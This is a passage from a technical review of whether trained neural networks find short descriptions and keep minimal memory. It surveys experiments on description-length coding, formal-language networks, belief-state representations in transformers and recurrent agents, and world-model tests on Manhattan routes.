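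In some problems the bias favours a rule with needless variation. Random ReLU networks favour functions that vary slowly. In the earlier die example, the rule with needless variation, R = 5 − X, is a straight line, while the rule without it, R = 2 − (X mod 3), jumps back up halfway through.

The experiments provide no direct evidence for minimal memory, because they all identify a network by its outputs. Even for the LSTM, Mingard and colleagues compared its classifications of film reviews, not the contents of its memory.

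The method could be extended to memory by recording what each random network stores. In the simplest case, a weight a writes the coin toss, coded as 1 or −1, into a memory unit, and a weight b reads it out, so the toss adds ab or −ab to the output. Suppose both weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and only pairs with |ab| at most 0.0001 are kept. About one draw in 1,000 passes. The writing weight is larger than 0.1 in size in 90 per cent of all draws, but in only 23 per cent of those that pass. Selecting for good behaviour therefore tends to weaken the stored signal but does not erase it. If the unit is never read out, the selection does not affect a, and the share stays at 90 per cent.

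The local learning coefficient λ does not show whether the toss is stored, either. This pair of weights contributes ½ to λ whether only a is zero, so that the toss never enters memory, or only b is zero, so that the toss is stored but never read.

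## Whether training finds short descriptions

Random sampling shows which functions are common before training. To find out whether training ends at a network with a short description, researchers need to measure how many bits it takes to describe the trained network. The usual methods come from the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as data compression.

### Codes for models and data

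Under this principle, MDL for short, the best model of a dataset is the one that minimises

L(model) + L(data | model).

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the second is the number needed to describe the data to someone who already has the model. Extra detail in a model is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model.

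Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, explain the idea with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the same images, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. If they share a model that gives the correct label probability p, a suitable code sends that label in −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit if p is 0.5 and about 0.014 bits if p is 0.99. The sum over all labels is the cross-entropy loss that classifiers minimise in training. But Bob does not have Alice's trained network, so she must send that too. A message that gives the parameters first and then the labels is called a two-part code.

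For large networks, the obvious two-part code does not compress the training labels. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so listing the labels without any model takes 50,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits. Blier and Ollivier calculate that the parameters of one network that labels 93 per cent of new images correctly take more than 428 million bits, at 32 bits each. A method designed to shrink networks still left 14 million bits, far more than the plain list of labels.

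### From a learning curve to model bits

Prequential coding avoids sending the parameters. Alice and Bob agree in advance on an architecture, its starting parameters and a training procedure. Alice sends the first few labels with a default code, and both then train identical networks on them. She uses the trained network's probabilities to encode the next labels, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. At the end Bob has all the labels and can train the final network himself. The total length is

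L_preq = Σ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where pᵢ is the network trained on the examples before the i-th. In practice researchers retrain only at intervals and encode a whole block of labels with each network. For CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier reached 45,300 bits in this way, 27 per cent of the length without a model, using a network that was right on 93.3 per cent of new images.

This total pays for both the labels and the network. The usual estimate of the network's share subtracts what the labels would have cost if Bob had had the final network from the start:

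model bits ≈ Σ [loss of pᵢ on example i − loss of the final network on example i].

The model bits in a prequential code are the area between the learning curve, which plots loss against the number of examples seen, and the curve's final level. Suppose the loss is 1 bit per label for the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 400 and 0.1 bits for the last 9,500. The prequential code takes 100 + 200 + 950 = 1,250 bits. At 0.1 bits per label, the final network would encode all 10,000 labels in 1,000 bits, so the other 250 are model bits. A network that needs more examples to reach the same final loss has more model bits.

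*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives two reasons why this estimate is a heuristic and not a bound. Each code length is only an upper bound on the shortest possible one, and subtracting one upper bound from another does not give an upper bound on the difference between the shortest lengths. The argument also shows at best that a program of the estimated length exists, not that it would run in a reasonable time.

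*Requential Coding* (2026) provides an actual code for the network. A teacher network trains on the real data and generates artificial examples to train a student network. The receiver keeps an identical copy of the student, so the message only has to identify the artificial examples. At each step this takes about as many bits as the divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, and the sum over all steps is the student's description length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* found that the prequential estimate was typically several times larger than the requential one, although the two correlated well.

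### Which cue a network learns

A two-part code also predicts which of several models a learner should choose, and the answer depends on the amount of data. For N examples, the expected total is the model bits plus N times the loss per example, which is a straight line in N. The totals of two models are equal at

N* = (difference in model bits) / (difference in loss bits per example).

If the more accurate model takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.05 bits per example, N* is 2,000/0.05 = 40,000. With 10,000 examples, it saves only 500 bits on the data, so the less accurate model gives the shorter total description. With 100,000 examples, the more accurate model saves 5,000 bits, which makes its total shorter.

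*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether neural networks switch models at the predicted sizes. The networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5, and each picture offered up to three cues: the digit's shape, its colour (red or green), and a watermark made of a column of black and white pixels at the right edge. The pictures were divided into two groups, and the colour that went with low digits in one group went with high digits in the other. Each group also had its own list of watermark patterns, so the watermark identified the group, and the group and colour together gave the label. A network could use the watermark only if it had memorised the patterns.

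In one setting there was no informative watermark and three-quarters of the pictures came from one group. Shape always gave the right label and colour gave it 75 per cent of the time, so the lowest loss possible with colour alone was 0.81 bits per picture. In the other setting the groups were equal in size, so colour alone was useless, and the team flipped 15 per cent of the labels. Using shape alone then left a loss of at least 0.61 bits per picture, while using colour and watermark together could bring the loss to zero. Each group had 50 watermarks, so this required memorising 100 patterns.

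Marty and colleagues predicted the switching points by training networks on data in which only one type of cue was informative and estimating the model bits from the learning curves. They also included partly trained networks as candidates, since a rough description of a digit's shape takes fewer bits than a full one. To observe the switches, they trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on datasets of many sizes, using AdamW and mild weight decay. They then shuffled one cue at a time across the test pictures and recorded which shuffle reduced accuracy most.

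As the datasets grew, the networks switched from colour to shape in the first setting and from shape to watermark in the second. The first switch happened at smaller dataset sizes when colours were noisier, and the second at larger sizes when the list of watermarks was longer, both as predicted. Across all the variations, predicted and observed switching sizes correlated at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the ideal compressor switches at a single dataset size. Marty and colleagues used only small networks and simple pictures because each point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch.

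The test is less independent than the correlation suggests, because the predictions come from the learning curves of the same kind of network. Marty and colleagues describe a simple model as one that a network learns quickly. The experiment shows that the speed at which a network learns each cue separately predicts which one it will use when several are present. This is a real finding about training, but it does not show that the chosen cue has a short program.

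### Prequential regret

Yang and colleagues give the link between learning curves and parameters a firmer basis. They define the prequential regret as the prequential code length minus the final network's loss on the training labels, which is the estimate of model bits given above. They then prove that, under a condition on the training, the expected regret is at least

H(θ | X) − H(θ | X, Y),

where θ is the trained parameters, X the training inputs and Y the training labels. If training involves no randomness, the second term is zero and the first is the average description length of the parameters, in a code suited to the parameters that the procedure tends to produce from those inputs. If training is random, the difference is the mutual information between the labels and the parameters, given the inputs.

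If M in the two-stage theorem is taken to be the network's parameters, the regret therefore limits how many bits about the training labels those parameters hold, but not what the network stores while it acts.

The condition requires the final network to give the training labels at least as much probability as someone would if they knew only the inputs, the final parameters and how the training procedure behaves. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold when the network fits its labels almost perfectly and many different sets of labels would have led to the same parameters. It fails if the network fits badly, or if it has memorised so much that its parameters nearly reveal the labels. Nobody can check the condition directly for a real network, because there is no usable formula for the distribution of trained parameters.

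Yang and colleagues therefore tested a consequence on 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 99 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The networks differed in depth, batch size, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). The researchers compared each network's regret with its generalisation gap, the difference between its performance on training data and on new data. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. An earlier estimate of the information in the parameters had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08 with these two measures. On CIFAR-100 the correlation was also above 0.9, with three outliers whose regret was negative. These were small networks with so much weight decay that they got fewer than a quarter of their training labels right, which violates the condition.

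Part of this correlation follows from the definition of regret. Each block of labels contributes to regret the loss of a network that has not yet seen the block, minus the loss of a network that has trained on it. For the last and largest blocks, that difference is close to the generalisation gap. The correlation is therefore good evidence that regret is a practical measure of how well a network generalises, but weaker evidence that short descriptions cause good generalisation. It also does not show that training minimises regret. The 540 networks had widely varying generalisation gaps, so ordinary training evidently reached networks with high regret as well as low.

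### Short for a particular learner

All these code lengths depend on the learner. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) presents the prequential code length as the information content of a dataset relative to a learning algorithm. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes that a full description of the data must also include the algorithm, so the complexity of the data is at most L_preq(D; T) + K(T), where D is the data, T is the learning algorithm and K(T) is its Kolmogorov complexity. K(T) cancels when comparing two solutions found by the same algorithm, but the comparison still depends on the algorithm, because solutions it learns easily get shorter code lengths.

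The dependence is most obvious in the code that Yang and colleagues use, where parameters have a short description if the training procedure often produces them. If a procedure ignored the labels and always returned the same billion random numbers, those numbers would have a description length of zero.

An experiment with cellular automata in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* shows how far learning speed and program length can diverge. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule gives the next value for each of the eight combinations of three cells, so it takes 8 bits to specify. The experiment trained language models to predict the result of running a rule for 48 steps from random rows of 64 cells.

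The models learned rule 15 quickly and almost perfectly, so the estimate of model bits was low. Under rule 54 the loss fell slowly throughout training, and the estimate was high. Under rule 30 the loss did not fall, and the estimate was low because the models had learned nothing. For each rule, a short program generates the correct answers, and the three programs differ only in the 8 bits that specify the rule.

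Prior training also changes the description lengths. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network pretrained on varied data has already absorbed structure that makes a complex cue easier to learn, so it should switch to that cue at a smaller dataset size. "Simple" in these experiments therefore partly means "quickly learned by this network from this starting point".

The networks in their experiment switched cues close to the dataset sizes that the learning curves predicted, which hints that learning speed is what matters. If an explicit code such as the requential one described each model in a third of the bits, an ideal compressor would switch at a third of the predicted sizes.

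### The simplest among the optimal regulators

The two-stage theorem applies only to a regulator with the smallest memory of all the optimal ones, so simplicity only decides between regulators that perform equally well. A compressor instead minimizes the sum of complexity and loss, so it can accept more of one to reduce the other. In the example with a switching point of 40,000, a compressor with 10,000 examples chooses a model that loses 0.05 bits on every example, although a better one is available. Because that model is not optimal, the theorem does not apply to it, however simple it is.

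In the second setting of Marty and colleagues, a regulator that sees all three cues can work out the label with certainty from colour and watermark, so the correct posterior depends on both. Below the switching point, the networks made such a trade by relying mainly on shape, which leaves the label uncertain. If such a network had to store its conclusion and act on it later, its memory would lack part of the posterior, so the bias towards short descriptions would have left it with too little information rather than too much.

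With enough data, the trade-off disappears, since any difference in loss eventually outweighs a fixed number of model bits. The smaller the difference, the more data this takes. If a model needs 2,000 extra bits and saves only a millionth of a bit per example, it takes 2 billion examples for the savings to offset the extra bits.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, analyse a learner that returns the rule with the shortest description among all those that fit every training example. Like the theorem, it puts fit first and simplicity second instead of trading one against the other, but its rule has to be right only on the training examples.

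They consider a language model that works through a nested calculation and writes every step into one long text. If the result of an inner step equals the final answer in every training example, then copying that result is a shorter rule than doing the calculation. They prove that a model can make no errors on new texts of the same kind and still fail when it has to solve one of the inner problems alone. A learner that prefers short rules would therefore copy, and only training examples on which copying gives a wrong answer can rule this out.

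### Exact networks for formal languages

The experiments so far estimate description length from training. A stricter test is to choose a task with a known short, exact solution and see whether training finds it.

Formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, provide such tasks. The language aⁿbⁿ contains every string of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. To predict the next symbol in such a string, a network has to remember how many a's are still unmatched, and it needs no other information about the a's. The task is therefore a small case of a regulator with memory.

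Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built an exact solution by hand, using an LSTM with three hidden units. One memory cell goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b. The network gives the correct probabilities for strings of any length, and it was right on every predictable symbol for all n from 1 to 1,500.

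The team then trained networks of the same size by gradient descent in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights and the precautions against overfitting. These precautions included an L1 penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values and an L2 penalty on the sum of their squares, which is the penalty behind weight decay. The network with the best validation loss got 77.3 per cent of the predictable symbols right. It had trained on strings with n up to 21 and was correct up to n = 72, but at n = 73 its count had drifted so far that it accepted strings with one b too few.

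The training loss barely penalizes this error. In Lan and colleagues' distribution, a string has n of at least 73 with probability 0.7⁷³, about 5 in a trillion. The exact network and the trained one had the same average loss to three decimal places, 0.358. Only a preference for simplicity could have led training to one over the other, so this is a fair test of whether such a preference exists.

L1 and L2 penalties favour the trained network over the exact one, because the exact network needs large weights, 127 and 254, to open and close its gates completely. Lan and colleagues evaluated the loss at points around each network, along two random directions in parameter space. With L2 at a strength of 0.1, the lowest penalised loss was about 37,200 near the exact network and 42 near the trained one. A strength of 0.1 is severe, but a milder penalty would not reverse the order. At a strength of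 one millionth, the penalty would be about 0.37 near the exact network, enough to double its loss, and 0.0004 near the trained one.

The description-length objective writes each weight as a fraction and counts the bits in its numerator, denominator and sign. A weight of 127 takes about 19 bits and adds 16,129 to the squared norm. A weight of 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, takes about 57 bits but adds 0.0005. The order reversed under this objective, with a lowest score of about 3,920 near the exact network and 5,880 near the trained one.

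In the area that Lan and colleagues plotted, the exact network was also the minimum of the description-length objective, but not of the L1 or L2 objective. The L1 and L2 result is stronger, because one better point nearby is enough to show that the network is not the global minimum. Showing that it is the global minimum of the description-length objective would require searching the whole space, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only neighbourhoods.

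The LSTM's exact solution has a short description but a very large norm. These results do not conflict with Musat's theorem on norm and Kolmogorov complexity, because the theorem covers a different architecture and applies only in the limit of very complex functions.

### More languages and a search without gradients

Abudy, Well and colleagues extended the comparison to six languages in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025). Besides aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, they used Dyck-1 (matched parentheses), Dyck-2 (matched parentheses and square brackets), nested additions, and a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language, they had an exact recurrent network, built by hand or found in earlier searches.

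Their description-length objective has no gradient, because a tiny change to a weight can turn a short fraction into a long one. They therefore used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that score better. The starting population included the exact network, so the experiment tests which networks are kept under an objective, not whether a search can find them. The table gives each selected network's length in bits and, in brackets, the gap between its loss on test strings and the theoretical optimum.

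| Language | Exact network | Description length | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) | 430 (13.0%) |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 (0.0%) | 366 (0.1%) | 602 (3.2%) | 736 (0.6%) |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 (0.1%) | 753 (7.5%) | 1,140 (10.7%) | 353 (15.1%) |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) | 1,757 (12.5%) |
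| Nested additions | 967 | 431 (−0.4%) | 1,268 (1.0%) | 1,200 (1.4%) | 3,004 (7.0%) |
| English fragment | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) | 2,625 (39.4%) |

The description-length objective gave the smallest gap for every language. Many of the larger gaps come from networks that assigned zero probability to a correct symbol. Abudy and colleagues replaced those zeros with 10⁻¹⁰ to keep the loss finite, so the exact percentages depend on that choice. When the algorithm could change only the weights, not the architecture, the differences were at most 1.3 per cent for the three easiest languages. L2 still left gaps of 11.2 per cent for Dyck-2 and 39.3 per cent for the English fragment.

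In the Dyck-2 result, the selected network trades accuracy for brevity. It is 252 bits shorter than the exact network but needs 8.75 more bits to encode the training strings, so its total is 243 bits lower, although the network is not optimal. By the formula for the switching point, the exact network would have the lower total only if the training set were about 29 times as large, assuming the extra loss per string stayed the same. Under the two-stage theorem, only the exact network would be a candidate, whatever the size of the training set.

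Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent from the exact weights, for the three languages whose exact networks can be trained this way. Training moved the weights away from the exact solution in every case. With no penalty, the loss on test strings hardly changed. With an L2 penalty, the gap rose from almost zero to 2.1 per cent for aⁿbⁿcⁿ and from 0.8 to 4.4 per cent for Dyck-1. The loss on the training strings rose as well, because the penalty favoured smaller weights over accuracy. They tried only one penalty strength, so the size of these changes is a poor guide to the effect of the much weaker weight decay in common use.

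The weights' description length increased far more than the test loss did. For aⁿbⁿ without a penalty, the description length rose from 274 to about 5,500 bits. This overstates how much the networks changed, because if training moves a weight from 1 to 1.0003, the fraction that encodes it becomes much longer while the network behaves almost as before. A code that allowed for rounding would give a smaller increase.

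### A description-length objective for transformers

These codes have no gradient, so the experiments don't show whether gradient descent would find short networks if it could minimise description length directly. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) constructed a differentiable description-length objective for transformers, the architecture of most large language models.

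The objective replaces each weight with a probability distribution. A weight that needs high precision gets a narrow distribution, which takes many bits to describe, while a weight that hardly matters can have a wide one, which takes few. The objective penalizes this description length, measured as the divergence of the distributions from a shared reference distribution, which training also adjusts. The reference can have several peaks, so weights that cluster around a few common values take few bits to describe.

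Shaw and colleagues proved that, as a transformer grows, the minimum of such an objective for any dataset comes within a constant of the shortest total description that any two-part code could achieve. A transformer can simulate any program within its limits of time and memory, and they showed how to set the weights so that their description length equals the program's length plus a constant. The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches the minimum.

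The experiment tested this on parity, the task of telling whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. The transformers had 42 layers. They trained on 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 digits and were tested on strings of 21 to 40 digits. One network started from weights that a compiler had produced from a short program, which goes through the string and flips a stored bit at every 1. The others started from random weights.

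| Starting weights | Objective | Optimiser | Model bits | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | Description length | Adam | 870 | 100% |
| Random | Description length | Adam | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
| Random | Description length | SGD | 2.4 million | 49.6% |
| Random | Ordinary loss | Adam | not measured | 56.4% |

Starting from random weights, Adam learned the training strings perfectly under both objectives. Under the description-length objective, it ended at a network whose description was over 3,000 times as long as the compiled network's. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) did not fit the training strings well. The compiled network had a much lower total, so the objective ranked the solutions correctly, but the optimisers failed to reach the better one.

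The failure also occurred on a far easier problem, in which a small network only had to copy four binary values. The reference distribution had collapsed to a single peak, so clusters of weights required a longer description. Shaw and colleagues suspect that this is one cause of the failure. They did not try every way of setting the starting distributions, so a better procedure may exist.

### Solutions that training reaches

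The experiments with formal languages and parity seem to contradict the close match that Marty and colleagues found. The results differ partly because the studies used different codes to measure description length. Marty and colleagues based theirs on how quickly their networks learned, whereas the codes for fractions and weight distributions do not depend on learning speed.

Prequential coding also describes only networks that the training procedure produces. It assigns no length to the exact counter for aⁿbⁿ or the compiled parity program, because gradient descent did not reach either from random weights. In the digit task, the networks learned every cue once they had enough data, and the estimated code lengths predicted which cue they would use first. In the other tasks, training never produced the short exact solution, so it was not among the alternatives being compared.

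Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, used an evolutionary search to minimise description length and obtained small networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and addition. The networks were simple enough for the team to prove that many of them are correct on inputs of any length. A search for short descriptions can therefore find a short exact solution that the architecture allows, while ordinary gradient descent on the same kind of task finds a network with a longer description that works only for the lengths that affect its training loss.

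## What trained networks keep in memory

Researchers have tested memory more directly by reading networks' internal states, since the length of a network's description does not reveal which observations it remembers. If a network has minimal memory, the posterior can be recovered from its state, and any two histories (sequences of past observations) with the same posterior leave it in the same state. Experiments on small networks support the claim that the posterior can be recovered. But histories with the same posterior usually leave a network in somewhat different states, and how different they look depends on how finely researchers measure.

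### Posteriors in a transformer's activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer sees only the tokens, so the best they can do is keep a posterior over the hidden states. Let η be the row of current probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ hold the probability of every move that emits token x. Seeing x changes η to

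η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One example repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown place in the pattern has a 1/3 chance of seeing the fixed 1 first and a 1/6 chance of seeing a random bit that came up 1. If the first token is a 1, the next is therefore the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second token is also a 1, it must be the random bit, so the next token is 0. The next token is also certain to be 0 after 1, 0, 1, 1, so a minimal memory would be in the same state after either history.

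The same example shows how next-token prediction can supply the rich set of tasks that the two-stage theorem needs. Before any token has arrived, 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after the sequence 0, 1, but then the token after next is certain to be 0. A network that merged these two situations would predict the next token just as well but do worse one step later. Shai and colleagues cite a 2001 theorem which implies that any recurrent network that predicts every next token as well as possible must keep in its state everything about the past that helps to predict the whole future.

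Their main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Its possible posteriors form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The team recorded the transformer's residual stream, the list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads and adds to, and used linear regression to predict the posterior from it. A two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional residual stream reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The error fell during training, so the architecture alone did not produce the pattern. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the data worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. When the team shuffled the posteriors among the histories, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

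A second process repeatedly emits two random bits and then their parity. It has 36 distinct posteriors, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The regression failed on each layer alone but succeeded on all the layers together. Distances between the recovered posteriors closely matched distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that did not affect its predictions until later tokens.

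These processes have at most five hidden states. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the full posterior to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a transformer could hold it only in compressed form. They did not test whether the network uses the recovered posterior to update its predictions.

### Why recovering the posterior is not enough

Regression finds the directions that best predict the posterior and does not test what the others contain. In the Mess3 experiment it used two of 64 dimensions, and the other 62 could have held a complete record of the tokens without changing the result. The regression therefore shows that the memory determines the posterior T, but it puts no limit on the excess information, I(X;M|T).

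Mess3 is also poorly suited to detecting excess information, because its fractal contains infinitely many posteriors and few histories are likely to share one. If no two histories share a posterior, the posterior identifies the history, and even a minimal memory would be a complete record. The parity process is more suitable because many histories lead to each of its 36 posteriors.

Still, a linear fit rules out a kind of memory that the theorem allows, one that holds only a raw recording of past tokens. Such a recording determines the posterior, but in general no weighted sum of the tokens equals it, because the update multiplies and divides probabilities. If a linear regression recovers the posterior, the network has already done most of that computation. Good prediction does not require a linearly readable posterior. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the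 parity process perfectly without one. Training therefore arrived at a more convenient encoding than it had to, which is evidence about its bias but not about how much the memory holds.

### Agents that have to remember

A recurrent network is closer to the theorem's setup, because it carries the past forward only in a hidden state of fixed size. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained five kinds of recurrent network to act in environments the networks could only partly observe. In one, a T-shaped maze, the first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor. The agent then has to walk the corridor, which is 50 or 100 steps long, and turn toward the treasure.

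The 50-step corridor has 102 combinations of position and treasure location, so the posterior contains up to log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits. The agents' rewards rose during training, as did the information their hidden states held about the posterior. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and no agent with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. The correlation between information and reward was 0.82. It was between 0.53 and 0.60 with the longer corridor, with random slips in movement, and in two environments where the agent climbs a mountain with only a noisy reading of its altitude.

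Five bits seems like a lot for a task that depends on remembering one observation. The networks probably kept more because they learned to predict the value of each action, not just which action was best. Future rewards lose 2 per cent of their value per step, so a treasure worth 4 points is worth about 1.5 from 50 steps away, and a network that predicts this has to keep track of its position. Predicting values therefore requires a network to remember more, as a richer set of tasks would.

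Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drift at random and don't affect rewards, and gave the agents noisy readings of them. These variables are similar to the irrelevant coin toss. During training, the hidden states came to hold less information about them and more about the relevant variables. The information about the irrelevant variables kept falling long after the agents had begun to act optimally.

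But the excess information did not reach zero. With four irrelevant variables, the hidden states still held more information about them at the end than about everything relevant. The agents that earned the maximum reward without the extra variables held at least 5 bits of relevant information. If the same was true here, the excess was also at least 5 bits, and each posterior corresponded on average to the equivalent of at least 32 equally likely memory states.

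The team trained a separate network to estimate the mutual information. This method gives a lower bound, so a falling estimate can mean either that information has left the hidden state or that it has become harder to extract. The method worked well in the maze without extra variables, where the estimates came close to the known maximum, but the true value for the irrelevant variables is unknown.

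### Recurrent networks that merge states

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, observed a network's representations of equivalent histories merge during training. The task was streaming parity, in which the network outputs, after each bit of a sequence, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A minimal memory for this task has two states, odd and even.

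They trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units to compute parity on all sequences of up to 10 bits. At every stage of training, they recorded the hidden state after each sequence, counted sequences with the same hidden state as one state, and drew a diagram of the transitions between states. At first, when the weights were small and random, the diagram had only a few states. As the network learned the training data, the diagram grew into a tree in which every sequence had its own state. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge until the diagram was finite. From then on, the network was correct at every sequence length they tried, up to 10,000 bits. Shaw and colleagues got much worse results on parity when they trained transformers from random weights.

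In Van Rossem and Saxe's explanation, merging starts while the network's outputs are still partly wrong. Suppose two histories call for the same outputs from now on, and the network already produces the correct outputs after one of them. Because the output changes smoothly with the hidden state, moving the other history's state towards the first one's improves its outputs too. The merging is therefore compatible with the fact that the loss provides no gradient for removing irrelevant information once the outputs no longer depend on it.

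They worked out the consequences for two nearby states that may move freely, with no weight decay or noise. When the two histories agree on all later targets, the final squared distance between them is

max(0, D₀ − N·r·g),

where D₀ is the initial squared distance, N is the number of continuations in the training data, r is the speed at which hidden states learn relative to the output map, and g is the average initial ratio of squared output difference to squared distance. If D₀ is 0.04 and r·g is 0.01, two continuations leave a squared distance of 0.02, while four or more bring the states together. If the histories disagree on any later target, the final distance is always above zero.

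The experiments matched the main predictions. All 103,460 pairs of sequences that merged had the same correct outputs after every possible continuation. Sequences merged only when there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough. The results were similar with tanh units and with randomly generated tasks of the same kind.

The converse failed, as van Rossem and Saxe expected from the theory. Many equivalent histories never merged, especially short ones, and the trained network had far more than two states. A standard algorithm for removing redundant states reduced its diagram to the minimal one, so the network behaved perfectly but kept redundant states in memory. If such a network had 16 equally common states, its memory would hold 4 bits, although the task needs only 1. The network needs only enough mergers to make the number of states finite in order to be correct on inputs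 of every length. Once the errors are gone, nothing in gradient descent drives further mergers.

In a transformer trained on subtraction in modular arithmetic, they found no clear merging in the hidden layer, although the attention patterns did merge.

### Equivalent routes through Manhattan

If a network's outputs differ after two equivalent histories, its memory must differ too, so we can detect the difference without examining the network's internals. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built two tests on this idea in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. The tests apply to any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules about which token may follow which.

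The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The model accepts a continuation if it gives each token in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1 per cent. The pair fails if the model accepts any continuation after only one of the histories. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model accepts the continuations that are valid after only one of them.

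The team trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for millions of routes between intersections in Manhattan. The state here is the current intersection and the destination. One set of routes consisted of shortest paths, another of shortest paths under randomly altered street lengths, and a third of random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn valid | Location recovered by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
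|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

All three models look excellent by the usual measures. The one trained on random walks distinguished different states almost perfectly, and a probe recovered its location 99 per cent of the time, but it treated equivalent routes differently in half of the cases. We would expect this if its memory contained the posterior plus extra information that affected the outputs.

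The models trained on shortest paths also fail the distinction test. Their training did little to make them learn the whole map, because most legal turns seldom appear in shortest paths. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of the turns with random valid ones, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99 to 69 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 8 per cent. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when half of its turns were replaced. Varied training data thus helped the network keep the information it needed, as the richness condition would suggest, but helped much less with discarding the rest.

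A network can have a low compression score without keeping excess memory. When street lengths are altered, the turns a driver has already taken are evidence about which streets are slow, so two drivers at the same intersection with the same destination can have different posteriors and good reason to expect different continuations. The threshold can also lower the score, because a pair fails if a continuation has a probability of 0.9 per cent after one route and 1.1 per cent after the other.

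A transformer trained on randomly generated Othello games passed both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly on both. Eight language models from 2024 or earlier solved seating puzzles with 77 to 100 per cent accuracy, but their compression scores ranged from 8 to 53 per cent.

### The same picture from two networks

A network that passes the compression test may still store information that never affects its outputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, a position paper by Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), illustrates how little the outputs can reveal by comparing two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the finished picture shows all of the network's outputs. The activity of any hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture.

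The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them. The team rearranged the network into layers without changing what it computes. They then used stochastic gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to copy the original's output.

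The skull is almost symmetrical. In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers and persist, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, the two halves match only in the final output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns, and changing any weight distorts the picture. The team got similar results with ReLU units and with two other pictures. They call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because the network computes the same thing separately in several places.

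The colour of most pixels depends little on which side of the skull they are on, yet the trained network seems to carry this nearly irrelevant information all the way to the last layer. That resembles excess memory, but Kumar and colleagues examined how the patterns are organised and did not measure information. A network could compute the same quantity in five places and hold no more bits than one that computes it once, because copies add nothing to the mutual information. Whether a network is fractured therefore does not determine whether its memory is minimal.

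### Language models that lose nothing

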